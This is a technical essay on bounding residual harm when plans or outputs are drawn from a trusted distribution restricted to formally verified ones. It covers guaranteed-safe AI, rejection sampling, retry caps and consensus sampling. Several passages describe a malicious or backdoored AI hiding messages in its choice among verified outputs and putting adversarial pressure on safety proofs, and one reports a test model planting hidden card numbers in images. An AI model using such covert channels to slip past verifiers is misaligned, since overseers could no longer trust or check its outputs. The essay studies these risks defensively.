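# Residual Risk When Sampling from a Base Distribution Restricted to a Verified Safe Set

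## What a safety proof covers and what it leaves out

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers already apply it to aircraft controllers and small operating-system kernels, where the requirement is fairly short and they understand the system's surroundings well. Some AI safety researchers want to extend it to powerful AI systems. The AI would propose a plan, such as a schedule for a power grid or a controller for a vehicle, and a separate program would check a proof that the plan is safe. People would act on the plan only if the proof passed the check.

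A safety proof covers only the harms that somebody wrote down. One proposal for dealing with other harms is to draw plans at random from a distribution that people have reason to trust, rather than search for the best plan that passes the safety check. The system discards the plans that fail the check and acts on one that passes. The residual risk is the probability that this plan is still harmful.

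### The guaranteed-safe framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the general approach. A guaranteed-safe system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world. The safety specification describes mathematically, in the world model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier either proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model or gives a sound bound on the probability that it fails to.

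The guarantee is relative to the world model: if the world behaves as the model describes, the plan's effects stay within the specification. The LessWrong post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* illustrates this with autonomous driving, where nobody is going to verify that Newtonian physics is correct, only that if it is, the car will not crash in some given situation.

The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification", and to overestimate them where feasible. This requirement is sensible, but it ties the model's coverage to the specification's. An effect that nobody thought to forbid need not appear in the model, and if it doesn't, checking against the model cannot reveal it. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 (none at all) to 7 (everything humans might want, in all contexts), and only level 7 would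 leave nothing out. Their worked examples, which include translating code between programming languages and screening orders for synthetic DNA, are far more modest.

### A correct proof of a harmful plan

Suppose a delivery van plans a trip down a city street at 50 kilometres an hour, ending with a ten-minute stop outside a hospital. The specification requires only that the van not hit anything. In the world model, the van reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs about 21 metres to stop. The plan keeps at least 30 metres of clear road ahead at that speed, and in the model nothing enters the gap from the side. The verifier correctly proves that the van hits nothing in the model.

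The van, however, stops in the ambulance bay. An ambulance has to wait behind it and a patient dies. The world model may have predicted all of this, including the length of the delay. But the verifier accepts the plan because of a gap in the specification, which has no clause about delaying other vehicles.

On another day, no ambulance comes but the street is icy. The same van, following the same plan, now brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs about 71 metres to stop, and hits a car that has stopped 30 metres ahead. The specification prohibited this collision, so the gap is in the world model, which did not include ice.

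A similar argument took place in the comments on the driving post. The post relied on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of driving rules, and its author first wrote that if everyone followed the rules, cars would "have" accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A critic replied that the road might be slippery, the software might misread the road layout, and real pedestrians do not follow the rules the proof assigns them. The author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for illegal acts, lightning, meteors and pedestrians who jump out. Another commenter listed ten ways criminals might use self-driving cars, including to block roads and deliver explosives. The author thought the rules already excluded some of these and that separate safeguards should handle others.

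Tom Dietterich, also commenting there, went further and argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect account of what the system does not know. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how much the assumptions shrink. The author agreed with him about the general claim, maintained the narrower one about cars, and added the phrase to the post's title. The phrase seems to describe correctly what such proofs achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues point to formally verified systems that attackers broke by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. A proof about software can remain valid after such an attack because it never described the hardware's physics.

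Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that shows how much better world models would help. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Somebody still has to supply ε. The bound also covers only the written specification, so an outcome the specification doesn't rule out, such as the blocked ambulance, counts as a success.

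They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety method also rests on assumptions about the world, usually unstated ones. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last argument is weaker against omitted harms than against inaccurate predictions. A model good enough for carrying out a plan has to predict whatever the plan's success depends on, but it can leave out the many side effects that don't affect success.

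Recent work on world models does not solve this problem. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors also enter through observation, memory, evaluation and execution. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that a verifier can analyse, and cites methods for measuring the error that simplification introduces. Measuring this error helps more when a model is somewhat wrong about braking distances than when it has no variable that represents a consequence.

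### Where the British programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work of this kind since 2024. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis for ARIA's programme, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI act only within agreed specifications, backed by proofs that a program could check. Human teams were to audit the world models, since every later guarantee would depend on them.

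The programme has since changed course. In November 2025, ARIA explained that it had cancelled a planned machine-learning phase because it expected ordinary progress in frontier AI to supply many of the same capabilities (ARIA 2025). Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, she judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and turns to verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million in funding and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. It is due to end in late 2027. Ammann also observes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so making proofs easier to produce does not solve the van's two problems.

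### Base distribution, verified set and loopholes

To quantify the remaining risk, let μ be the base distribution, the probability distribution over plans from which a procedure draws candidates before any check. For example, μ could be a language model's distribution over answers to a fixed request. Let S be the verified set, which contains every plan that the verifier accepts, and let a = μ(S) be the acceptance probability, the chance that the verifier accepts a single draw.

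An unmodelled harm is a harm that the specification or the world model does not represent, like either of the van's accidents. The loophole region L consists of the plans in S that are nevertheless harmful, and μ(L) is the loophole mass. If the verifier makes no errors and the specification tolerates no modelled harm, every plan in L does unmodelled harm. Whether a plan is harmful depends on the conditions under which someone carries it out, so L has to be defined using the actual conditions on the street, including the ice.

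Removing every plan outside S and rescaling the rest to sum to one gives the restricted distribution:

μ(x | S) = μ(x) / a for a plan x in S, and 0 for any other plan.

The rescaling multiplies the probability of each accepted plan by the inflation factor 1/a, where a is the probability that the verifier accepts a plan drawn from μ. If L is the set of harmful plans that the verifier accepts, then the residual risk, the probability that the chosen plan is harmful, is μ(L)/a. Developers can estimate a by running the verifier on draws from μ. Estimating μ(L) is much harder, because they would already have added any reliable automatic test for L to the verifier.

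That formula assumes a random draw from the restricted distribution, but there are other ways to choose from S, usually by ranking the plans on a score such as profit or delivery time. A maximizer takes the accepted plan with the highest score. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of a distribution, ranked by score, so it falls between the maximizer and the plain random draw.

### Reasons for stopping short of the best plan

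Even if every candidate has a proof of safety, choosing the one with the highest score can cause harm, because the score can favor behavior that the proof doesn't cover. For example, a proof might not cover whether a delivery van blocks an ambulance bay. If parking there saves a minute, a planner that optimizes only for delivery time will choose the bay.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the general problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A formal measure of harm may match people's judgement well in ordinary situations but diverge from it once a system optimizes against the measure. Partly for this reason, they exclude specifications with no upper limit. They write in a footnote that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Once a plan does so, a planner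 gains nothing by optimizing further against the specification. The requirement does not determine which of the satisfying plans to use, though, so a planner with a separate score for profit or speed can keep optimizing that score within S.

The same concern came up earlier in the discussion of *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft by Dalrymple (davidad). A commenter summarizing the plan noted that anything able to find a policy that satisfies the safety theorem "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". The commenter hoped that the policies that passed would do some milder kind of optimization, and reported that Dalrymple agreed this should be possible and planned to demonstrate it.

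Dalrymple's own remarks on random choice address a more specific danger. In a May 2024 comment on the Alignment Forum post of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, he considered a malicious AI that hides messages in irrelevant details of engineering designs, all of which it proves safe. If a thousand designs pass, the choice of one among them can carry about ten bits. He thought that training with a GFlowNet objective would penalize both needless complexity and "heavily biased sampling of equally complex solutions". (A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, learns to sample solutions in proportion to a reward, where an ordinary optimizer would look for the single best.)

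He explained the idea in a comment under the self-driving post. If only one output satisfies the specification, there is no room for a hidden message. If several outputs differ only in something like the order of their parts, the system can sort them into a standard form. If they differ in behaviour, one can try to limit the channel to perhaps two bits a day by bounding how many distinct behaviours pass. Often too many will pass to keep the channel that small. For those cases he proposed entropy regularization, which trains the system to spread its choices across the acceptable solutions. He hoped to bound how far the system's behaviour diverges from the centre of all correct behaviours, which would also bound how much information the optimizer could send out through a biased choice. He added that he had not worked out all the details. The exchange also covered how pushing the leak towards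 zero would slow the computation, and how even one bit per sentence adds up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 sentences.

So the comment supports randomness as a defence against a hostile chooser. It offers little reason to think that a randomly chosen verified plan is harmless, and the centre of all correct behaviours differs from a base distribution that people trust because of its origin. A commenter whose reply appears in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* made a related objection to the earlier argument: an AI can manipulate people by leaving information out, which need not make a design more complex, and stopping one route to harm gives no assurance about the others. The commenter called the appeal to unbiased sampling little more than hand-waving. This is a fair objection to calling the result "guaranteed safe". Random choice could still lower the risk by a useful amount, depending on μ(L)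 and a.

### A running example

In an example with invented figures, the verifier accepts 100 of every 10,000 plans from the base distribution, so a = 1%. Another 500, or 5%, would do harm that the specification and the world model represent, and the verifier rejects all of them. One plan in the 10,000 would do unmodelled harm, and the verifier accepts it, so μ(L) = 0.01%.

| Plans per 10,000 draws | Effect | Verifier's decision |
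|---|---|---|
| 500 | modelled harm | rejects |
| 9,400 | no harm | rejects, for want of a proof |
| 99 | no harm | accepts |
| 1 | unmodelled harm | accepts |

Most of the rejected plans are harmless. A verifier accepts a plan only when it can prove that the plan meets the specification, and it will fail to find a proof for many good plans.

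## How discarding unverified plans changes the probability of harm

In the running example, filtering raises the risk of unmodelled harm from 0.01% to 1%, because the verifier accepts only 100 of every 10,000 plans, including the single loophole plan. That plan is no more dangerous than before, and the verifier works correctly.

The system can filter without a list of the accepted plans. It draws a plan from μ, runs the verifier, and draws again if the verifier rejects the plan. For a plan y in S, the probability of k rejections followed by y is (1 − a)ᵏμ(y). Adding this up over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives

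μ(y) × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …] = μ(y)/a,

which is the restricted distribution. Adding up μ(y)/a over the loophole region gives the residual risk, μ(L)/a. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove the same equivalence for language models whose every output has to satisfy a strict constraint, such as containing a certain word. It holds if the draws are independent and the system keeps going until something passes; a cap on retries changes the sum.

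Filtering raises every accepted plan's probability by the same factor, so the odds between any two of them don't change. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about where people first cultivated potatoes. If the base model makes "South America" 100 times more likely than "Africa", and both sentences satisfy the constraint, the first is still exactly 100 times more likely after filtering. They see this as an advantage because the model keeps its knowledge. The effect is neutral for safety, since loophole plans remain as likely relative to the other accepted plans as they were before.

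### A bound that needs no list of loopholes

People may have a fair idea of how often plans from the base distribution cause harm without knowing which of the harmful ones would pass the verifier. Let U be the set of all plans that do unmodelled harm, whether or not the verifier accepts them. With an error-free verifier and no tolerated modelled harm, U contains every loophole plan, so

residual risk = μ(L)/a ≤ μ(U)/a.

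The two sides are equal when the verifier accepts every plan in U, as it does in the running example. If μ(U) is larger than a, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. This is a reason to leave modelled harm out of the bound. Including the 5% of plans that do modelled harm would raise the bound in the running example to 5.01% divided by 1%, or 501%, even though the verifier rejects all of those plans.

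Harms also differ in size. Let c(y) be any non-negative cost of plan y. Its average under the restricted distribution is

E[c | S] = (1/a) × Σ μ(y)c(y), summed over the plans in S, ≤ E[c]/a.

The bound includes the harm from rejected plans, so it is exact only when those plans cause no harm. Suppose delivery plans from the base distribution delay ambulances by three seconds on average and a = 1%. Then verified plans delay them by at most 300 seconds on average. If half of the base distribution's total delay comes from plans that the verifier rejects, verified plans actually delay them by 150 seconds on average.

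The cost must not be negative for any plan. Otherwise, large benefits among the rejected plans could bring the base average down to zero, and the bound on the average cost of accepted plans would then be zero even if all of them did damage.

These bounds hold even if nobody has described the harm. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) rely on the same property in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. They combine the outputs of several generative models, some of which may be malicious, and bound the risk for every possible set of unsafe outputs at once. They note that the results extend to any bounded, non-negative cost. They also warn that a set of unsafe outputs cannot represent harms that arise only from many interactions, a limitation that also applies to U. For example, a plan that sends one van down a quiet street may be harmless on its own but harmful if a thousand vans follow similar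 plans.

The factor 1/a had already appeared in work on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted a model that is at most 2ᵏ times as likely to produce any given output as a model that never saw the copyrighted work. One of their algorithms draws from an ordinary model and keeps the output only if its probability is within that limit. Discarding the rest raises the probability of what remains, so the limit they can prove is 2ᵏ divided by the acceptance probability. If the algorithm accepts half its draws, this limit is twice 2ᵏ.

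The cost bound also works for filters that are less reliable than a proof. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a learned safety model that gives each output a score between 0 and 1 and accepts it if the score is at least b. A perfect scorer would give every unsafe output 0, so each unsafe output that passes has a squared error of at least b². Squared error is a non-negative cost. Its average among accepted outputs is therefore at most its average under the base distribution divided by the acceptance probability, and the share of unsafe outputs among the accepted ones is at most

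(mean squared error) / (b² × acceptance probability).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a mean squared error of 0.0025, the bound on the unsafe share of accepted outputs is 2% if the filter accepts half of all outputs. If it accepts only 1%, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing even though the filter's average error is very low. Wachi and colleagues call the unsafe share "contamination" and distinguish it from "amplification", the further rise in risk when a system picks the accepted output with the highest reward.

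*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for making reasoning models safer by training them on their own filtered answers, gives a different kind of bound. For any score between 0 and 1, filtering shifts the average by at most 1 − a, where a is the acceptance probability. This limits both how much usefulness a filter can remove and how much harm it can add. At a = 99%, neither can change by more than one percentage point. For rare harms, dividing the base probability by a gives a much tighter limit. At the same acceptance probability, a harm with a base probability of 0.01% can rise only to about 0.0101%. This ratio bound is the tighter of the two whenever the harm's base probability is below a.

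### Likelier plans, but not always more harm

It would be easy to conclude that filtering multiplies unmodelled harm by 1/a. It does multiply the probability of each surviving harmful plan by 1/a. But the verifier also discards some of the harmful plans, often for reasons that have nothing to do with the harm, and their probability goes to zero. The total changes by

P(U | accept) / P(U) = P(accept | U) / P(accept).

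The right-hand side, which we call the acceptance ratio, is the rate at which plans with unmodelled harm pass verification divided by the rate at which all plans pass. Filtering lowers the probability of unmodelled harm if this ratio is below 1 and raises it if the ratio is above 1.

Suppose we draw ten million plans from the base distribution. The verifier accepts 100,000 of them (a = 1%), and 1,000 of the ten million would do unmodelled harm (0.01%). The risk after discarding the rejected plans depends on how many of those 1,000 the verifier accepted.

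| Plans with unmodelled harm | Number accepted | Acceptance ratio | Risk after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass at 1%, like plans in general | 10 | 1 | 0.01% |
| all pass | 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
| pass at 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001% |

In every row, each harmful plan that passes the verifier becomes 100 times as likely as before. If acceptance is independent of harm, the verifier also removes 99% of the harmful plans, so the total probability of harm stays the same. The running example matches the row where all harmful plans pass, because its only harmful plan passes. Which row is closest to a real system depends on what the harmful plans have in common with the plans the verifier can prove safe.

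A low acceptance probability therefore does not prove danger. With a = 1%, the acceptance ratio could be anything from 0 to 100. A high acceptance probability is more informative because the ratio cannot exceed 1/a. If the verifier accepts 90% of plans, filtering cannot raise the probability of any unmodelled harm by more than about 11%, and developers can know this without finding any loopholes.

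### When the total risk falls

So far the count leaves out the harm that the verifier exists to prevent. Let m be the base probability of modelled harm, u the base probability of unmodelled harm and r the acceptance ratio, and assume that no plan does both kinds of harm. An unfiltered draw is harmful with probability m + u. A verified plan is harmful with probability ru, since the verifier has removed all the modelled harm. Filtering therefore lowers the total exactly when

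m > (r − 1)u.

If r is 1 or less, discarding unverified plans lowers the total probability of harm whenever there is any modelled harm to remove. If every plan with unmodelled harm passes, so that r = 100, the total falls only if the probability of modelled harm was above 0.99%. With the running example's 5%, the total falls from 5.01% to 1%. With only 0.1%, it rises from 0.11% to 1%.

This is a difficulty for the proposal, because people would choose a base distribution for its low rate of harm. The safer the base distribution is against the harms in the specification, the less risk the verifier can remove and the more the result depends on r.

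Counting harmful plans can also be misleading when the harms differ in severity. Suppose each modelled harm is a dented bumper with severity 1 and each unmodelled harm is an injury with severity 100. With 5% modelled harm and r = 100, verification prevents all the dents and reduces the probability of harm fivefold, but the expected severity per plan rises from 0.06 to 1, about seventeenfold.

An unfiltered draw may not be a realistic alternative, either. The specification can require that a plan accomplish its task, and plans drawn from a trusted base distribution may seldom do so. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a small model that they think is unlikely to hide harmful content in its outputs is restricted to valid answers, such as correct proofs of a theorem. The model would rarely produce such a proof without the restriction. If it succeeded once in a million attempts,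 the inflation factor would be a million. Nobody would use its unfiltered attempts, because nearly all of them would be wrong. The fair comparison is with another way of getting a proof, perhaps from a more capable but less trusted model.

### Added checks and time-outs

Suppose developers add another check after the verifier. It passes a fraction t of the accepted plans, loopholes included, and a fraction h of the loophole plans. The loophole mass shrinks to hμ(L) and the acceptance probability to ta, so the residual risk becomes

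hμ(L)/(ta) = (h/t) × the old residual risk.

A check that passes half of the accepted plans but only 5% of the loopholes cuts a 1% risk to 0.1%. If it still passes half of the accepted plans but passes all of the loopholes, the risk doubles to 2%. Discarding half of the plans at random leaves the risk at 1%.

When plans go through several checks in a row, the checks' ratios multiply, but developers have to measure each ratio on the plans that passed the earlier checks. A second copy of the same deterministic check passes every plan that reaches it, so its h and t are both 1.

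A time limit on the verifier is also a check of this kind. Proofs about careful plans can be long, for example because the plan covers many contingencies, while a crude plan that exploits a gap in the specification may be easy to verify. In the running example, suppose a shorter time limit reduces the accepted plans from 100 to 20 in every 10,000, and the loophole plan is among the 20. Then t is 20%, h is 1, and the residual risk rises from 1% to 5%, only because the verifier ran out of time on 80 good plans.

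More computing power can have the opposite effect. If a better proof search finds proofs for another 100 harmless plans, the risk falls from 1% to 0.5%. The existing loopholes remain, but they make up a smaller share of the accepted plans. This happens only if loopholes are rarer among the newly accepted plans than among those the verifier accepted before.

Adding a correct clause to the specification can leave the residual risk unchanged. Suppose the verifier accepts 1,000 plans for a van, of which six block an ambulance bay and four rely on the road being dry when it is icy. The residual risk is 1%. The developers add a clause that forbids blocking emergency access, and the verifier correctly rejects the six plans that do so. But it can prove the new clause for only 400 of the remaining 994 plans, perhaps because its map is vague about kerbs, and it discards the rest. If the 400 include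 all four icy-road plans, the risk is still 1%, now entirely from icy roads. Had the verifier been able to prove the clause for all 994, the risk would have fallen to about 0.4%. Developers therefore need to know how many good plans a clause will remove, as well as how many bad ones, before they adopt it.

### Why no other distribution over the verified set has a better guarantee

A system could choose among the verified plans in some other way, such as giving each one an equal chance. If people know only that harmful plans are rare under μ, no other method has a lower worst-case probability of harm than drawing from the restricted distribution. If they know which plans are harmful, avoiding those plans is better.

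To see why, let ν be any distribution that gives all its probability to S, and let R be the largest value of ν(y)/μ(y). Then ν(y) ≤ Rμ(y) for every plan in S. Add this up over S. The left-hand side comes to 1 and the right-hand side to Ra, so R is at least 1/a. If R equals 1/a, the two sums are equal, and since no term on the left exceeds its partner on the right, every pair must be equal too. So ν(y) = μ(y)/a for every plan in S, and ν is the restricted distribution. (If ν ever chooses a plan to which μ gives zero probability, R is infinite.)

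The largest ratio limits the probability of every set of plans. Vyas and colleagues prove this by adding up the limits on the individual plans in the set. If the harmful set contains only the plan with the largest ratio, the limit is exact, so 1/a is the smallest multiplier that can protect against every possible set of harmful plans. Kalai and colleagues prove a more general version for several models, of which at least s are safe. For each output, they average the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, then rescale the results to sum to one. If the total before rescaling is Z, no method that always returns an output can guarantee a factor below 1/Z, and only theirs guarantees 1/Z.

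An example with three verified plans shows how the alternatives compare. Their base probabilities are 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, so a = 1%.

| Choice among the three plans | Probabilities | Largest ratio to the base | KL divergence from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| restricted distribution | 50%, 30%, 20% | 100 | 6.64 bits |
| equal chances | 33.3% each | 167 | 6.75 bits |
| always the rarest plan | 0%, 0%, 100% | 500 | 8.97 bits |

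Giving every plan an equal chance makes the rarest one 167 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This can be less cautious than it looks, because the people or models behind the distribution may have avoided that plan for good reason.

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(ν‖μ) = Σ ν(y) log(ν(y)/μ(y)).

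For each plan drawn from ν, we take the logarithm of how many times more likely the plan is under ν than under μ. The measure is the average of these logarithms over many draws. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, so a plan twice as likely under ν as under μ counts as one bit in the average. Swapping ν and μ generally changes the result.

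Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, treated this quantity as a kind of squared distance. He considered a starting distribution and a convex set of permitted distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. He called the permitted distribution with the smallest divergence from the starting one its "I-projection", by analogy with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane, and showed that there is at most one when the set is convex. The distributions that give all their probability to S form a convex set, and the I-projection of μ onto it is the restricted distribution.

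In this case the proof takes only a line or two. For a plan in S, μ(y) equals a times μ(y | S), so ν(y)/μ(y) is 1/a times ν(y)/μ(y | S). Taking logarithms and averaging over ν gives

KL(ν‖μ) = log(1/a) + KL(ν‖μ(· | S)).

The first term on the right is the same for every ν. The second is zero if ν is the restricted distribution and positive otherwise. The smallest possible divergence is therefore log(1/a), and only the restricted distribution attains it. Csiszar compared identities of this form to Pythagoras' theorem. Kim and colleagues prove this identity for constrained language models, and Lee and colleagues state it as a lemma for models with a safety filter.

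Both results contain 1/a because restricting the base distribution multiplies every surviving plan's probability by the same factor, so the average and the maximum of that factor agree. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures, numbered by an "order", that includes KL divergence at order 1 and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio at order infinity. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, point out that when one distribution is another restricted to a set, all of these measures equal the logarithm of one over the set's probability.

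For other distributions, a small KL divergence can be poor protection against rare harm. In the running example, the restricted distribution gives the loophole a probability of 1%. Raising that to 2%, and scaling down the other accepted plans to make room, doubles the residual risk but adds less than 0.006 bits to the KL divergence from the base, which was 6.64 bits. Vyas and colleagues face the same problem. To turn a KL limit into a limit on an event's probability, they have to assume that the log-ratio stays close to its average, and they add an error term for when it does not.

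The KL result is better understood as describing how little filtering disturbs the base distribution. Lee and colleagues use it to explain why a model trained on its own filtered answers should keep more of its reasoning ability than one trained on another model's. In their tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its average reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. But the classifier that filtered the training answers, Llama-Guard-3, also scored the HarmBench answers. The measured drop therefore covers only harm that the classifier detects, and any harm it misses could pass the filter and also go uncounted in the test.

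The classifier would also have rejected many of the model's ordinary answers to harmful requests. To increase the number of accepted answers, Lee and colleagues put an instruction to refuse before each harmful request. Kim and colleagues address low acceptance by training a second model to imitate the restricted distribution and sampling from it until an output passes. Both methods save computation and somewhat change the relative probabilities of the accepted outputs, but neither can avoid the minimum.

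Suppose the original model passes the verifier 1% of the time and a retrained model passes half of the time. Relative to the retrained model, the inflation factor is only 2. But if people's confidence is based on the original model's record, they have to compare with the original, and the largest ratio is still at least 100. To use the smaller factor, they would need separate evidence of how often the retrained model does unmodelled harm.

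## Retrying, abstaining and filtering step by step

Drawing plans from μ until one passes the verifier is a form of rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The accepted plan follows the restricted distribution exactly.

The system always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − a it has to start again, so the average number of draws N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − a)N, which gives N = 1/a. At a = 1% the system needs 100 draws on average, but 37% of runs are still unsuccessful after 100 draws and 5% after 300.

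The inflation factor is therefore also the average number of draws needed to get an accepted output. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, add that the number of draws in a run is an unbiased estimate of this factor. One run gives a very noisy estimate, but a system can collect evidence about 1/a by logging its retries. Strict requirements can make the number of draws impractical. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for database test scripts, and only 2 of its 500 outputs fitted the required grammar. At that rate, a usable script takes about 250 draws on average.

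### A cap on retries

Suppose the system gives up after R draws and abstains, which means that it returns no plan or a fixed fallback. The chance of k rejections followed by a loophole plan is again (1 − a)ᵏμ(L), and adding this up for k from 0 to R − 1 gives

probability of returning a harmful plan = μ(L) × [1 − (1 − a)ᴿ] / a.

The expression in square brackets is the probability of returning any plan at all. It never exceeds 1, so the risk is at most μ(L)/a. The risk is also at most Rμ(L), because the system makes at most R draws and each lands in the loophole region with probability μ(L). Together,

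probability of returning a harmful plan ≤ min(R, 1/a) × μ(L).

The table assumes that a = 1% and that the loophole mass is one in a million.

| Maximum number of draws | Chance of returning a plan | Chance of returning a harmful plan | Risk per returned plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6 in a million | 100 in a million |
| 100 | 63% | 63 in a million | 100 in a million |
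| no cap | 100% | 100 in a million | 100 in a million |

The limit Rμ(L) doesn't depend on the acceptance probability a, so it holds even when a is unknown. Suppose developers measured a at 1% on ordinary requests, but then a request arrives where the only plans that pass are loopholes, with a total probability of one in a million. Without a cap, the system keeps drawing until it finds one, and harm is certain. With a cap of ten draws, the chance of harm is at most ten in a million.

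As the last column of the table shows, a cap reduces harm only by making the system act less often, because any plan the system returns comes from the restricted distribution, whatever R is. Operators can easily undo the cap by resubmitting a request after the system abstains. If they resubmit up to nine times, a cap of ten draws becomes a cap of 100.

Abstaining can also cause harm. Keeping a delivery van in the depot is usually harmless, but it might not be if the van is carrying blood for a hospital. If the fallback causes harm with probability f, the total risk is a weighted average of μ(L)/a and f, with the chance of abstaining as the weight on f. The cap therefore lowers the total risk only if the fallback is safer than a typical verified plan. In the example with ten draws, the system abstains about 90% of the time. A fallback with a risk of one in a thousand would bring the total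 to about 914 in a million, compared with 100 in a million without a cap.

### Consensus sampling

The cap is useful only if μ(L) is small, and people may not trust any single model that far. Kalai and colleagues make the weaker assumption that, among several models, at least s are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm, consensus sampling, is a capped form of rejection sampling in which the chance of accepting an output depends on the probabilities the other models assign to it.

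In each round, the algorithm picks one of the models at random and draws an output from it. It then computes the probability that every model gives to this output, and accepts the output with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities).

If it hasn't accepted anything after R rounds, it abstains.

In an example with three models, two are safe, so s = 2. The third is malicious and produces a particular harmful output with probability 30%, while each safe model produces it with probability one in a million. The algorithm draws this output in about 10% of rounds, almost always from the malicious model. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the two smallest probabilities (one in a million) divided by the average of all three (about 10%), which is about once in 100,000 draws. The chance of returning the output in a given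 round is therefore one in a million, the same as under a safe model. If all three models give an output the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it when drawn.

The cancellation in this example is general. The chance of drawing an output is the average of all the models' probabilities, so the chance of drawing and accepting it is the average of the s smallest probabilities. For each output, that average is no larger than the average over the s safest models. Summing over the unsafe outputs and the R rounds bounds the risk by R times the average risk of the s safest models. The bound still holds with a verifier, because an extra reason to reject an output can't raise the chance of accepting it in any round.

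The same reasoning limits how much information hidden messages can carry. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm behaves exactly like a procedure that draws R outputs from the safe models and lets the other models influence only which of these it returns, or whether it abstains. A choice among R + 1 possibilities carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits for ten rounds. Dalrymple worried about a similar channel, in which an AI hides messages in its choice among verified designs.

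The algorithm abstains if none of its R rounds accepts an output. This happens with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the chance that a single round accepts one. Z depends on how much the models agree. The overlap of the safe models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any of them gives to the output. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they have no output in common. When the safe models are in the majority, Z is at least their overlap divided by s. With three models, of which two are safe and overlap by 20%, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ. It takes 44 rounds to bring this bound below 1%, which raises the risk bound to 44 times the safe models' average risk. Without a safe majority, the risk bound still holds, but the unsafe models may be able to make the algorithm abstain.

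Kalai and colleagues tested this on images. They wrote 30 prompts and used the image-generating model Janus-Pro-7B as two ordinary sources. A third source used the same model to invisibly embed a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials at any setting, and it abstained in 37% of trials with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. These abstention rates are close to the 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% expected from the formula. Z was about one half because the two ordinary sources were identical and the third never produced ordinary pictures.

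Kalai and colleagues present this easy test as a sanity check. The hidden-number source put all its probability on one picture at a time, so its pictures were very easy to tell apart by their probabilities. Even so, 30 trials can't rule out an unsafe rate of up to 12%. In a second test, they drew strings of 64 random bits and had the unsafe source plant a secret of 1 to 16 bits. The algorithm suppressed long secrets far more than short ones. A one-bit secret appears by chance in half of all strings, so the safe sources produce it too.

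The main practical obstacle to consensus sampling is that models may overlap too little. Two models that overlap by 90% at every token (a word or piece of a word) could overlap by as little as one part in 38,000 over a hundred tokens. Kalai and colleagues hope real models overlap more, because a model that starts with one style of punctuation tends to keep using it. They expect more overlap for short or tightly specified answers, and suggest having large models write brief hints for a small trusted model that produces the answer. Consensus sampling also does little against failures the models share. A backdoor planted in one model has no effect if enough of the others are clean, but some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) work on many models.

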